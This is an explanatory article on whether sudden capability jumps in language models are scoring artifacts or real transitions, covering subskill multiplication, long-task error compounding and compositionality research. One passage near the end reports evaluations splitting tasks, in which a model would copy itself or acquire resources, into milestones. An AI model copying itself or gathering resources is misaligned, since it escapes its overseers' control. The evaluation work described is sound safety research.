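# Theoretical models of genuinely sharp capability transitions in language models

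## What makes a jump in capability real

Most capabilities of large language models improve gradually as developers build larger models and train them longer. A few seem to appear suddenly, when a somewhat larger model succeeds at a task that a series of smaller ones failed almost completely. The standard example is multi-digit arithmetic.

Researchers disagree about what a sudden jump in capability is. Some think the capability grew steadily and the scoring rule hid the growth. Others think the capability itself jumps, perhaps because a task needs several simpler abilities at once, because skills link into a network at some threshold, or because training moves the model abruptly from one internal arrangement to another. The difference matters for forecasting because the right measurement could reveal hidden growth in small models, whereas a jump in the capability itself might give less warning,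 or none.

### Prediction, loss and scale

Language models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words, or single digits and symbols. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers that start out random. Training adjusts them step by step to raise the probability of the tokens that came next in the training text. The training loss measures how badly the model predicts. For a single token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so the loss is 0 if that probability was 1 and about 0.69 if it was one half. The model's loss is the average over a large amount of text.

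Scale can mean the number of parameters, the amount of training data, or the training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Parameters and compute have often grown together, but they don't have to. DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of its predecessor Gopher but used about as much compute. As any of the three grows, the loss tends to fall along a smooth curve. Researchers call this regularity a scaling law.

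Performance on particular tasks is less orderly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent when it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Plotted against scale, performance stays near random guessing until a critical scale, then rises well above it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the definition includes neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although Wei and colleagues clearly meant both.

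In one example from Wei and colleagues, a benchmark of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed near zero over several orders of magnitude of compute and then rose sharply at 2 × 10²² FLOPs (13 billion parameters). Google's LaMDA models rose on the same benchmark at 10²³ FLOPs (68 billion parameters). On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, models of about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, and models of 70 to 280 billion did much better. But a threshold found in one family of models is a poor guide to how many parameters the capability needs in general. Google's PaLM, with 62 billion parameters, scored above chance on 14 tasks where LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suspect that better training data or differences in architecture explain this.

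### How a smooth change can produce a steep score

Wei and colleagues themselves noted that small gains could accumulate but look like a jump on a test that requires every token of a long answer to be correct. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo modeled this effect mathematically and then tested it in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023).

Suppose that the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters $N$, so that the loss is $(N/c)^{\alpha}$ with $c$ positive and $\alpha$ negative. Since the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability $p$ of the right token, $p = \exp(-(N/c)^{\alpha})$, which climbs smoothly towards 1. Now let the task require $L$ right tokens, as in a sum with $L$ digits, and give a mark only for a perfect answer. If each token is right independently of the others, the expected score is $p^L$. A gentler rule, token edit distance,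 counts the tokens that one would have to add, delete or change to repair the answer. Its expected value is about $L(1-p)$, a straight line in $p$. For a five-token answer the two rules compare like this:

| Probability that one token is right | Chance of a perfect answer | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 0.50 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.80 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.90 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.05 |

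From the first row to the second, the model gains a whole correct token on average, and the exact-match score barely leaves zero.

Other features of testing can add to the effect. Multiple-choice grading gives full marks when the right option has the highest probability and nothing otherwise, so a tiny shift in probability can change the score on a question from 0 to 1. Short tests can miss rare successes. A model that solves one problem in 10,000 will usually score zero on a test of 500 problems. And if a model family includes only a few large models, the plot may have no points where the rise happens.

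Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, using GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Exact-match accuracy jumped as the models grew when the answer had four or five digits. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved smoothly with model size. Larger test sets showed that even the smallest models scored above chance by exact match, and that accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers grew longer, as $p^L$ predicts.

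They then turned to BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tests that had produced many of the reported jumps. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed possible jumps, and more than 92% of the jumps in an earlier hand-annotated list appeared under two metrics, multiple-choice grade and exact string match. If the jumps came from the tasks themselves, we would expect them to appear under every reasonable metric. For LaMDA, whose outputs were public, the researchers replaced multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, the squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the truth, and the jumps disappeared. They could also create jumps by choosing a different metric. A small image network's reconstruction error fell smoothly with size, but its "reconstruction ability" appeared suddenly when they counted only the images with an error below a chosen cut-off.

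This is strong evidence that some famous jumps were products of scoring, but it has limits. Schaeffer and colleagues admit in a footnote that the independence assumption is false, but they keep it because the resulting curves look like the published ones. Several of the models were closed to outsiders, so part of the analysis relies on published scores. In the preprint, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that the researcher's chosen metrics "created" emergent abilities. In the conference version, they claim only that metrics *can explain* them, and they state outright that language models may still have emergent abilities. Some readers drew a stronger conclusion. According to CSET, the Science Committee of the US House of Representatives wrote that the work had "debunked" the earlier paper.

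### Whether the smoother measure is the right one

A metric can be smooth because it ignores the structure of the task. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi et al., 2024) illustrates this with the sum of 10 and 11, which is 21. The answer 22 is off by one and the answer 11 is off by ten, but token edit distance scores them the same because each has one wrong digit. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724, where the answer 2724 also has one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. Edit distance can therefore improve steadily without steady improvement in addition. This doesn't show that a better metric would jump, which someone would have to test by proposing one and plotting it.

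Berti and colleagues also object that the smooth accuracy curves in the mirage paper use a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look mild. This is a fair objection to the paper's captions, which use the word "evaporate" for the jumps. It weakens the underlying argument less, because $p^L$ predicts a steep rise in accuracy and the issue was whether that rise follows from something gradual. Their criticism of the BIG-Bench analysis is stronger. They say the analysis counted a jump only if the total improvement exceeded 100 times the typical step between neighbouring models. Four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90% would have a ratio of only 8.5, though few people would call that series gradual.

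The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, compares the situation to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump increases continuously with training, while her probability of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Both curves describe the same athlete. Barak still denies that all emergence is a mirage. Many real tasks, and long chains of reasoning in particular, succeed only if every step succeeds, and before anyone has solved such a task it is often unclear what the steps are. Someone who can predict the loss of the next model exactly may then still be unable to predict which tasks it will solve. (The product rule applied to whole subskills, in place of tokens, is the simplest theory of a jump that is more than a scoring effect.)

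Quanta Magazine reported that Jason Wei, the first author of the 2022 paper, thinks only the right answer matters for abilities like arithmetic. CSET adds that researchers devised the smooth metrics only after they had seen the jumps, which leaves open whether anyone can pick the right metric beforehand.

Some jumps remain when the metric is changed. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, followed models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through training and plotted their performance on MMLU and a similar exam set, C-Eval, against the training loss. Accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score all began to improve only once the loss fell below a threshold. A jump caused purely by the scoring should have disappeared under the last two metrics. But both exams are multiple-choice, so a model has to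 handle the format as well as know the answer, and the threshold may partly reflect when it learns the format.

The evidence for other supposedly real jumps is weaker. Berti and colleagues cite French–English translation, which jumps under BLEU, a score that compares short word sequences in the output with a reference translation. But in simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, BLEU fell sharply when the error rate per token rose only slightly, so it is hardly a neutral measure. Sun and Wang, whose work Berti and colleagues review, analysed two collections of 1,186 and 4,569 models from a public leaderboard and did not find the classic sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. However, pooling so many differently built models could blur thresholds that occur at different sizes in different families.

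*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, attributes some reported cases to the choice of metric, but notes that sharp transitions also appear in continuous metrics, in the losses on single examples and in internal representations during individual training runs. According to the review, it is still an open question which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in internal mechanism.

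### Three meanings of "sharp"

Much of this disagreement turns on the word "sharp", which can stand for three different claims.

The weakest claim is that the score is steep on one metric for one task, and $p^L$ is enough to make it true. A stronger claim is that the capability is steep, meaning that what the model can do on the task changes quickly under any sensible measure, including those that give partial credit and respect the task's structure. The results of Du and colleagues are evidence of this kind. The strictest claim is that the change is a phase transition, meaning that it would become non-smooth if the system were infinitely large. A steep capability need not be a phase transition, because a curve can be steep but smooth at every size, and a phase transition can look gradual in a small system.

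The terms for the strict claim come from statistical physics. A control variable is the quantity someone varies, such as the temperature of water or, for a language model, the number of parameters, amount of data or number of training steps. A phase is a range of the control variable over which the system's properties change relatively smoothly, and a phase transition is a change from one phase to another. An order parameter is a measured quantity that is near zero before the transition and grows once the underlying structure has formed. Lubana and colleagues give the example of a measure of how regularly the bonds between particles line up, which increases when a cooling liquid forms a crystal.

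*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes the two main types of transition in standard physical terms. In a discontinuous (first-order) transition, the order parameter jumps from one value to another, as density does when water boils. In a continuous (second-order) transition, it grows from zero without a jump, but its slope changes suddenly at the critical point, as iron's magnetisation does when the metal cools. Fluctuations become very large near a continuous transition, so they might serve as a warning sign. At a discontinuous transition, the two phases can coexist.

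Every real system is finite, so every real transition shows finite-size rounding, in which a sharp corner or jump becomes a smooth curve. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) presents a theory of how one type of circuit forms in a language model, with the amount of training data as the control variable. At any finite size, the measured quantities vary smoothly with the amount of data, and they become non-smooth only in the infinite-size limit.

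A majority vote is the simplest example of a sharp transition. If each voter independently chooses yes with probability 0.55, a majority of 101 voters chooses yes about 84% of the time, and a majority of 10,001 almost always does. As the number of voters grows, the probability of a yes majority, plotted against each voter's probability of choosing yes, approaches a step at one half. The range over which the outcome is uncertain shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of voters. If the strict claim is true, the transition should therefore narrow as the system grows, which can be tested. Anyone who makes the claim must also specify whether the system grows in number of skills, length of text or width of network.

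The formula of Schaeffer and colleagues fails this test. Under their power law, $N$ must grow by a factor of about $22^{1/|\alpha|}$ to raise exact match from 10% to 90%, and this factor does not depend on the answer length $L$. A longer answer moves the rise to larger models but leaves its width on a logarithmic axis unchanged, so multiplying token probabilities in this way gives a steep score without a phase transition.

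An order parameter for a language model has to measure something other than the score whose jump needs explaining. Lubana and colleagues include this requirement in their definition of emergence, under which a model must improve abruptly on several tasks and have learned a structure that underlies the jump. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell set a stricter standard, which Berti and colleagues adopt. They hold that establishing emergence requires a simplified description of the model's internal mechanism that predicts the behaviour without reference to the individual parameters, and that no accuracy curve, smooth or abrupt, can settle the question. Few of the 137 abilities in the list that accompanied the 2022 paper have been tested this way.

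A precursor is anything measurable in a smaller or less trained model that, according to a theory, must appear before the capability does. In Schaeffer and colleagues' account, it is the probability of each correct token, which improves with each larger model in the family. Wei and colleagues had found something similar on six BIG-Bench tasks, where the loss on correct answers fell even at model sizes where scores were still near random. But they could not use this to predict the scale at which scores would rise. A useful precursor would have to predict that scale, or at least narrow the range.

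Any theory of a real jump should therefore specify whether it predicts a steep score, a steep capability or a phase transition. It should also specify what a small or half-trained model must already show, if the theory is right, while its score on the task is still flat.

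## Tasks that need several subskills at once

Many tasks are composite, meaning that they require several simpler abilities, or subskills, and fail if any one of them fails. A model can improve steadily at every subskill while its score on the composite task stays near zero, because it rarely gets all the subskills right in the same attempt until each one is reliable. If a task needs ten independent subskills and each works half the time, the model completes the task about once in a thousand attempts. If each works 90% of the time, it completes the task about 35% of the time.

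Schaeffer and colleagues used the same arithmetic for the tokens of an answer. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) applied it to the abilities needed to produce the answer. They proposed that this multiplicative effect partly explains why large generative models acquire some capabilities suddenly.

### An experiment with three concepts

Okawa and colleagues tested the idea on diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. These aren't language models, but researchers can easily request a combination of properties that never appeared in training and check whether the image has them.

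Each image showed one circle or triangle, either red or blue and either large or small, which gives eight classes of object. The model received a code of three binary digits, one per property, instead of a written description, so it couldn't fail by misreading a sentence. The 5,000 training images came from only four classes: large red circles and the three classes that differ from them in one property. Okawa and colleagues then asked the model for images of the other four classes. Three of these differ from the nearest training class in one property (distance 1), and the small blue triangle differs in two (distance 2).

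To score the images, the researchers trained three simple classifiers, called probes, to estimate shape, colour and size respectively. The score for a class is the product of the probabilities that the probes assign to the requested properties. If each probability were 0.5, the score would be 12.5%.

The model learned the training classes first, then the classes at distance 1, and the small blue triangle last. By the fourth epoch (pass through the training data) it drew roughly the right shapes and sizes, but at the tenth its objects were still mostly red. It began to produce blue objects at distance 1 around epoch 20. Small blue triangles appeared only around epoch 40, and their score rose suddenly. Progress looked smooth when the researchers gave each property separate credit instead of multiplying the probabilities. For example, if shape and size are each right 95% of the time and colour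 improves from 10% to 90%, the average of the three rises from 67% to 93%, while the product rises from 9% to 81%.

The experiment is weaker evidence for multiplication than it first appears. Colour was the limiting subskill, and once the other two factors are close to 1, the product follows the colour curve. Most of the sudden rise therefore comes from the model learning colour late, which multiplication doesn't explain. Rarity doesn't explain it either, since "blue" was no rarer in the training classes than "triangle" or "small".

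The three factors also came from the same images as the composite score, so their product matched the score by definition. A real test would measure the colour subskill on other images and use it to predict the composite score. Here, that test would have predicted the composite skill too early, because the model could draw blue objects at distance 1 about twenty epochs before it could draw small blue triangles.

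The ordering by distance was more robust. When Okawa and colleagues added background colour as a fourth property, the model again learned nearer classes before farther ones. They found roughly the same order on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photographs, using gender, smiling and hair colour as the properties. One class at distance 1 improved before the training classes did, which they attribute to the gender imbalance in the data.

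They also varied the number of training images in one class from 0 to 300. About ten images were enough for the model to start changing colours, but it learned to change shapes only after the number passed a critical threshold. A theory about combining subskills can't explain this threshold, because it occurs within a single subskill.

### A toy model of learning every part

Okawa and colleagues also give a toy model, with training steps as the control variable. Suppose that at each step the model has a probability $p$ of learning a given subskill, if it hasn't learned it already. The probability that it still lacks the subskill after $t$ steps is $(1-p)^t$, so the probability that it has learned it is $1-(1-p)^t$. If a task needs $n$ subskills, and the model learns each independently and never forgets one, the probability that it has learned them all is

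$$P = \left(1-(1-p)^t\right)^n.$$

Solving for $t$ gives the step at which this probability reaches a chosen level $P^*$:

$$t^* = \frac{\ln\left(1-(P^*)^{1/n}\right)}{\ln(1-p)},$$

rounded up to a whole step. With $p = 0.05$ the model gives these values:

| Subskills needed | Step at which P reaches 50% | Steps from 10% to 90% | Time to 90% divided by time to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 43 | 22 |
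| 3 | 31 | 53 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 53 | 58 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 97 | 60 | 1.8 |

On an ordinary time axis, performance rises more gradually when a task needs more subskills. The rise from 10% to 90% takes 43 steps for one subskill and 58 for ten, and the steepest slope falls from about five percentage points per step to about two. Extra subskills add a long flat stretch at the start, which makes the later rise look sudden. Okawa and colleagues write that a higher degree of composition gives "much sharper learning dynamics", but the rise is steeper only relative to the time already elapsed, as the last column shows.

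This is because the outcome depends on the expected number of missing subskills, $n(1-p)^t$. When $n$ is large, $P$ is about 10% when this number is 2.3 and about 90% when it is 0.1, so the number has to fall by a factor of about 22. Each step reduces it by 5%, so this takes about 60 steps regardless of $n$. Multiplying $n$ by ten delays the rise by about 45 steps but does not lengthen it.

Because the delay grows slowly, Okawa and colleagues expect an explosion of capabilities if training continues long enough. Ten binary properties allow 1,024 combinations, yet the toy model has a 50% chance of having learned all ten subskills by step 53. This assumes that a model can combine the subskills once it has learned each of them.

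The toy model's other assumptions are also doubtful. Subskills may share internal machinery, so that learning one speeds up another, or the model may fail to learn them separately. In one run, Okawa and colleagues trained a model on classes in which one value of a property appeared only on small triangles, and the model drew small triangles where it should have drawn small circles. Further training on an added class didn't fix this, and for some additions it erased combinations the model had already learned, so the no-forgetting assumption failed too.

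The subskills can also differ in difficulty. If the model learns two of three subskills with probability 0.05 per step and the third with probability 0.01, it has an even chance of having all three at about step 74. It would have an even chance of having the third subskill alone at about step 69. The number of subskills then hardly matters, because the hardest one largely determines when the model can do the composite task, as colour did for the diffusion model.

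### Whether anything jumps

The factor of 22 also appeared in Schaeffer and colleagues' formula, and the algebra is the same. A 22-fold reduction required a fixed multiple of the model's size in their formula, but here it requires a fixed number of training steps, because the probability that a subskill is missing falls exponentially with training. How quickly the composite score rises therefore depends on how the individual subskills improve.

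In the toy model, the transition narrows extremely slowly on a logarithmic time axis as subskills are added. With infinitely many subskills it would become a step, like the majority vote among infinitely many voters. A task would need about 60 trillion subskills for success to rise from 10% to 90% while the elapsed time grows by only a tenth. At any realistic number of subskills the transition is broad, and no new structure forms inside the model that could serve as an order parameter.

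Taken literally, the toy model has each subskill either absent or present in a single run, so the composite capability jumps at the step when the last subskill appears. The smooth curves are averages over many runs. The model assumes these jumps and doesn't explain them. If the subskills instead improve gradually within a run, there are no jumps.

The composite capability is arguably still sharp, because the task requires every part to succeed. A small blue triangle is wrong if the task asked for a small red one, and one mistake in a calculation makes the result wrong even if every other line is good. *SWE-IF* (2025), a benchmark for code written to instructions, counts a task as solved only if the code satisfies every instruction. A metric that gives partial credit wouldn't suit someone who needs code that meets all the instructions. Even the best models satisfied a single instruction less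 than 90% of the time, and with three or more instructions most advanced models fell below 50%.

Unlike the number of subskills a task needs, the number of tokens in an answer depends partly on how a developer splits up text. The same numeral can be one token or five, but any correct solution has to get the shape, the colour and the size right.

The argument against calling this a real transition is that the composite score contains no information beyond the subskill scores. It is their product, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms and improves smoothly if every subskill does.

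Both arguments are correct, but they are about different questions. If partial solutions are useless, what the model can do for a user does change quickly compared with the long flat stretch before it, though this change is not a phase transition. A measure that gives partial credit will show smooth progress if partial solutions have some value.

### Long tasks and small errors

Multiplication matters most when the parts are steps in a long task. If a model performs each step correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others, and can't repair a mistake, it completes $t$ steps with probability $p^t$. As Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out, the length it can complete with probability $s$ is then

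$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

A model has even odds of completing a task of about 7 steps if its accuracy per step is 90%, 69 steps at 99%, and 693 steps at 99.9%. Each halving of the error rate roughly doubles this length. Test scores for single steps can therefore appear to level off just as long tasks become feasible. A model with 98% accuracy per step completes a 200-step task about 2% of the time, compared with 13% at 99% accuracy and 82% at 99.9%.

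Sinha and colleagues tested models on a long task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave the models a dictionary that assigned integers between −99 and 99 to five-letter words. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. The researchers used Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

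All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, this would have taken 69 turns. Larger models lasted more turns before making a mistake, although their first-turn accuracy was nearly the same as that of most smaller models.

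Models that reason before answering can complete much longer tasks. Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even the large DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 failed beyond six. Among the reasoning models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If each addition were an independent step, these lengths would correspond to accuracies of about 99.81% and 99.99% per step, a difference too small to detect with an ordinary short test. But a model can in principle add a list of numbers in parallel, so the steps in this test needn't be sequential. The turn-by-turn version avoids this problem because the model receives each number in a separate turn.

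### Failures that depend on one another

Accuracy on individual turns fell as the exercise went on, although the formula assumes constant accuracy. Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations. Longer text might have made the task harder regardless of its content, or the models might have been more likely to err after seeing their own mistakes, which the researchers call self-conditioning. To distinguish between these, they replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

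Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, and it fell further as the researchers added errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy, an effect called self-conditioning. Qwen3 models that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering didn't show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Deleting older turns from the text also helped models without this training. Telling models to check their earlier work gave mixed results, because the checking used up context space and introduced new errors.

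The probability of an error-free run is the product of each step's accuracy given that all the earlier steps were right. Self-conditioning doesn't make this product fall faster, because it begins only after a mistake, when a strictly scored run has already failed. The decline in step accuracy that occurs even with a correct history does reduce the chance of a perfect run.

Self-conditioning does distort forecasts made from average step accuracies. Suppose a model gets the first of two steps right 90% of the time. It then gets the second right 90% of the time after a correct first step, but only 50% of the time after a mistake. The second step's average accuracy is 86%, so multiplying the averages predicts 77% success on the whole task, but the true figure is 81%. Self-conditioning does reduce the final success rate if a model can go back and repair its mistakes, because it makes recovery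 harder.

If subskill failures tend to occur together, a composite task succeeds more often than the product of the subskills' success rates. Take ten subskills that each work 90% of the time. If their failures are independent, the task succeeds 35% of the time. If all the failures fall on the same attempts, it succeeds 90% of the time, and the composite score rises no later than the subskill scores. If no two failures coincide, every attempt has exactly one failure and the task never succeeds.

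*Sanzaru* (2026), a benchmark in which teams must work out how to communicate, gives an example of failures that cluster. In 79% of trials, teams completed a task that required one correct cut. If cuts succeeded independently at that rate, teams would complete the five-cut version 31% of the time, but they completed it 52% of the time. A team that has found a working protocol for the first cut can reuse it for the others. These figures are rough, because each combination of model and task variant had only nine trials.

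Some parts of a task may also matter more than others. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that most of the risk of error in a long text comes from a small share of key tokens, and they cite an estimate that about 9% of tokens depend on distant context. If every token in a 1,000-token answer had a 1% error rate, almost no answers would be perfect. If only 90 tokens carried that risk, about 40% of answers would be perfect. They suggest that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, which would make long outputs more reliable than the simple formula implies. But their argument relies on other people's results, and no one has yet measured all its quantities on a single benchmark.

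Differences between tasks also make transitions less sharp. The research organisation METR measures how the success rate of AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks over many steps, falls as tasks take humans longer to complete. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fitted the early results fairly well. Under that rule, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, and an agent can handle tasks about three times longer at 50% success than at 80%. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports tasks four to six times longer, so success falls more gently with length than the rule predicts.

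Ord had warned in a footnote that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce such a pattern. Suppose a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time on half the tasks and 99% of the time on the other half. If every task has 500 steps, the average success rate is 31%. Applying the average step accuracy of 99.45% to every task would instead predict 6%.

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis and concluded that agents become less likely to fail the further they get into a task. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves of this kind can't establish such a decline, because a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates can produce the same curve. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative, and in METR's public data Zhao found no evidence that failure rates decline within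 tasks. For five leading models in the older of two data releases, the results count against a constant or falling rate. These results depend on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, and in the newer release they also depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

### What should be visible before the jump

If multiplication explains a jump, developers should be able to predict it well in advance from smaller or less trained models. The subskills of those models should be measurable and rising while the composite score is still close to zero, and the product of the subskill scores should forecast the composite score. Suppose ten independent subskills each work 50%, 60% and 70% of the time in three successive models. The composite scores would be 0.1%, 0.6% and 2.8%, and a short test could easily fail to detect this progress. The subskill scores would show it clearly, and a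 developer who expected them to reach 90% in the next model could forecast a composite score of 35%.

Evaluators already estimate a model's chance of completing a whole task from its results on parts of the task. As *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) recounts, Phuong and colleagues (2024) took tasks in which a model would copy itself or acquire resources, divided them into milestones, and ran each milestone ten times from a prepared starting point. On a task with four milestones, two Gemini models failed every run, and the researchers estimated the probability of completing the whole task at below 1 in 2,700. Højmark and colleagues (2024) later found that estimates built from milestones can understate success on the whole task. A prepared starting point may differ from the one an agent would reach by itself.

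Even if the subskills are independent, small measurement errors compound. If ten subskills each have a true accuracy between 88% and 92%, the forecast for the composite task ranges from 28% to 43%. The method also requires a list of the subskills, which may not be available in advance, as Barak pointed out in *Emergent abilities and grokking*.

Two limits hold even when failures are not independent, provided that evaluators measure the subskills on the composite task itself. The composite score can't exceed the score of the weakest subskill, so a single missing subskill predicts failure. The composite's failure rate also can't exceed the sum of the subskills' failure rates, so ten subskills with 99% accuracy each guarantee at least 90% success.

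Good performance on each subskill in isolation does not guarantee good performance on tasks that combine them. In *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), models that could perform most of the skills well one at a time averaged at most 7.6% when they had to apply two in a single call.

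## When the subskills are present but cannot be combined

A model that has every subskill may still have to learn how to combine them. It has to notice that a task calls for several skills, apply each at the right step, and use the result of one step as the input to the next. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) tested models on composite tasks they had to learn from examples in the prompt, and found that recognising the composition and matching skills to steps were crucial.

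The probability of completing the task then has two factors:

$$P(\text{task}) = P(\text{all parts succeed}) \times P(\text{combination succeeds} \mid \text{all parts succeed}).$$

The second is the combination factor, which the plain product rule sets to 1. If three independent subskills each succeed 95% of the time, all three succeed together 86% of the time. With a combination factor of 0.02, the model completes the task 1.7% of the time. If the next model has the same subskill scores but a combination factor of 0.9, it completes the task 77% of the time, a 45-fold increase.

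If the combination factor rises gradually from one model to the next, the composite score does too, so a sharp transition in the composite capability requires a sharp rise in the factor.

### The compositionality gap

A model may know that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, yet fail to say what year Barack's wife was born. Press and colleagues (2022) documented this failure in OpenAI's GPT-3 models, using questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic facts, and called it the compositionality gap. The gap is the share of questions a model gets wrong among those for which it knows both facts, which equals one minus the combination factor. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) recount in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* that the gap was considerable and did not shrink as models grew.

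Results for newer models are somewhat different. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, tested 18 two-step tasks, such as naming the birth year of a book's author or the Spanish translation of a word's antonym. The average gap on four of these tasks fell from 72% to 39% between the Llama 3 models with 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, and from 74% to 49% between the OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 32 billion. The combination factor therefore roughly doubled in both families. The increases shrank as the models grew, and the factor did not rise at all between the Llama models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. This does not look like a jump, although an average over four tasks could hide a jump in one of them.

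The gap was smaller for models that reason in writing before they answer. It was 18% for o4-mini against 49% for GPT-4o, and 31% for DeepSeek-R1 against 41% for DeepSeek-V3. This may be because a model that writes down the intermediate result can read it back and doesn't have to pass it along internally, but o4-mini is proprietary, and Khandelwal and Pavlick decline to name a cause.

Their most awkward result for forecasters is that, across the 18 tasks, how often the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model got every step right did not correlate with how often it also got the composition right.

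### Two-step inference after very long training

Wang and colleagues trained small language models from scratch to test whether they could learn to combine facts without writing out the steps. The researchers invented 2,000 entities and gave each one 20 facts relating it to others, for a total of 40,000 facts. The training data included each fact on its own, along with two-step examples built from only 95% of the facts. The other 5% never appeared in the two-step training examples.

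After about 14,000 training steps, the model had learned over 99% of its training examples but scored at most 9.2% on new two-step questions about facts it had met in other combinations. After around 50 times as many steps, it got nearly all of these questions right. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. On two-step questions about facts it had seen only individually, the model still scored zero after 2 million steps.

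The delay depended on the ratio of two-step examples to individual facts in the training data, which was 7.2 in this run. When the researchers raised the ratio to 18, accuracy on new combinations reached 96.7% before the model had finished fitting the training data. Adding entities at a fixed ratio did not have this effect. Larger models learned in fewer training steps but followed the same pattern.

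The researchers then looked inside the model and found that they could read off the linking entity (Michelle, in the example above) at the fifth of its eight layers throughout the delay. When they replaced that internal state with the state from a different question, the answer hardly ever changed at first, but it changed much more often later in training. The model had been identifying the linking entity all along without using it to produce the answer. Using it required a second lookup in the upper layers, which had to acquire their own copy of the facts. Nothing in training led those layers to copy a fact that never served as a second step, which explains the score of zero.

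A comparison task supports this explanation. To say which of two people is older, a model can look up both ages in the same layers at the same time, so it doesn't need a second copy of the facts. Models trained on comparisons did generalise to facts they had seen only individually, not in comparisons, again after a long delay.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to large language models. By the paper's figures, reaching near-perfect accuracy took roughly a thousand passes through the data, whereas developers of large models often make only one. The improvement was also spread over hundreds of thousands of training steps, so it was late but not especially abrupt.

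### Rewarding the combination directly

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used it to teach a model to combine skills, separately from teaching the skills themselves. They wrote 25 functions that transform a string of characters, for instance by reordering or filtering it, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct all 25, one at a time. They then trained the model further on some of the functions, without showing their definitions, and tested it on nested problems built from the others.

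| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions to pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |

The model trained on single functions got about 90% of single-function problems right, so it would have solved about 81% of pairs if its errors were independent. Its combination factor for pairs was at most about 0.3. If the model trained on pairs was equally good at single functions, its factor was about 0.8 for two functions and 0.4 for three. It also solved about 15% of problems with four functions. It ignored or misread the nesting much less often than the first model, and 55% of its failures were errors in applying a single function.

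Part of what the model learned seems to have been how to combine skills in general. Training on strings raised its accuracy to 35% on three-level problems in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model had learned the basic Countdown skills but had never trained on combined Countdown problems.

Practice on individual skills also wasn't enough in *OMEGA* (2025), where models often scored above 69% on single mathematical skills after reinforcement learning but still mostly failed problems that needed two of them. Yuan and colleagues point out that this training never required the model to combine skills. Training on composed tasks can improve the individual skills too, as *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found. The arrangement of the parts matters too. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in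 *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models learning Countdown mastered solutions that split the work evenly before solutions that form a long one-sided chain.

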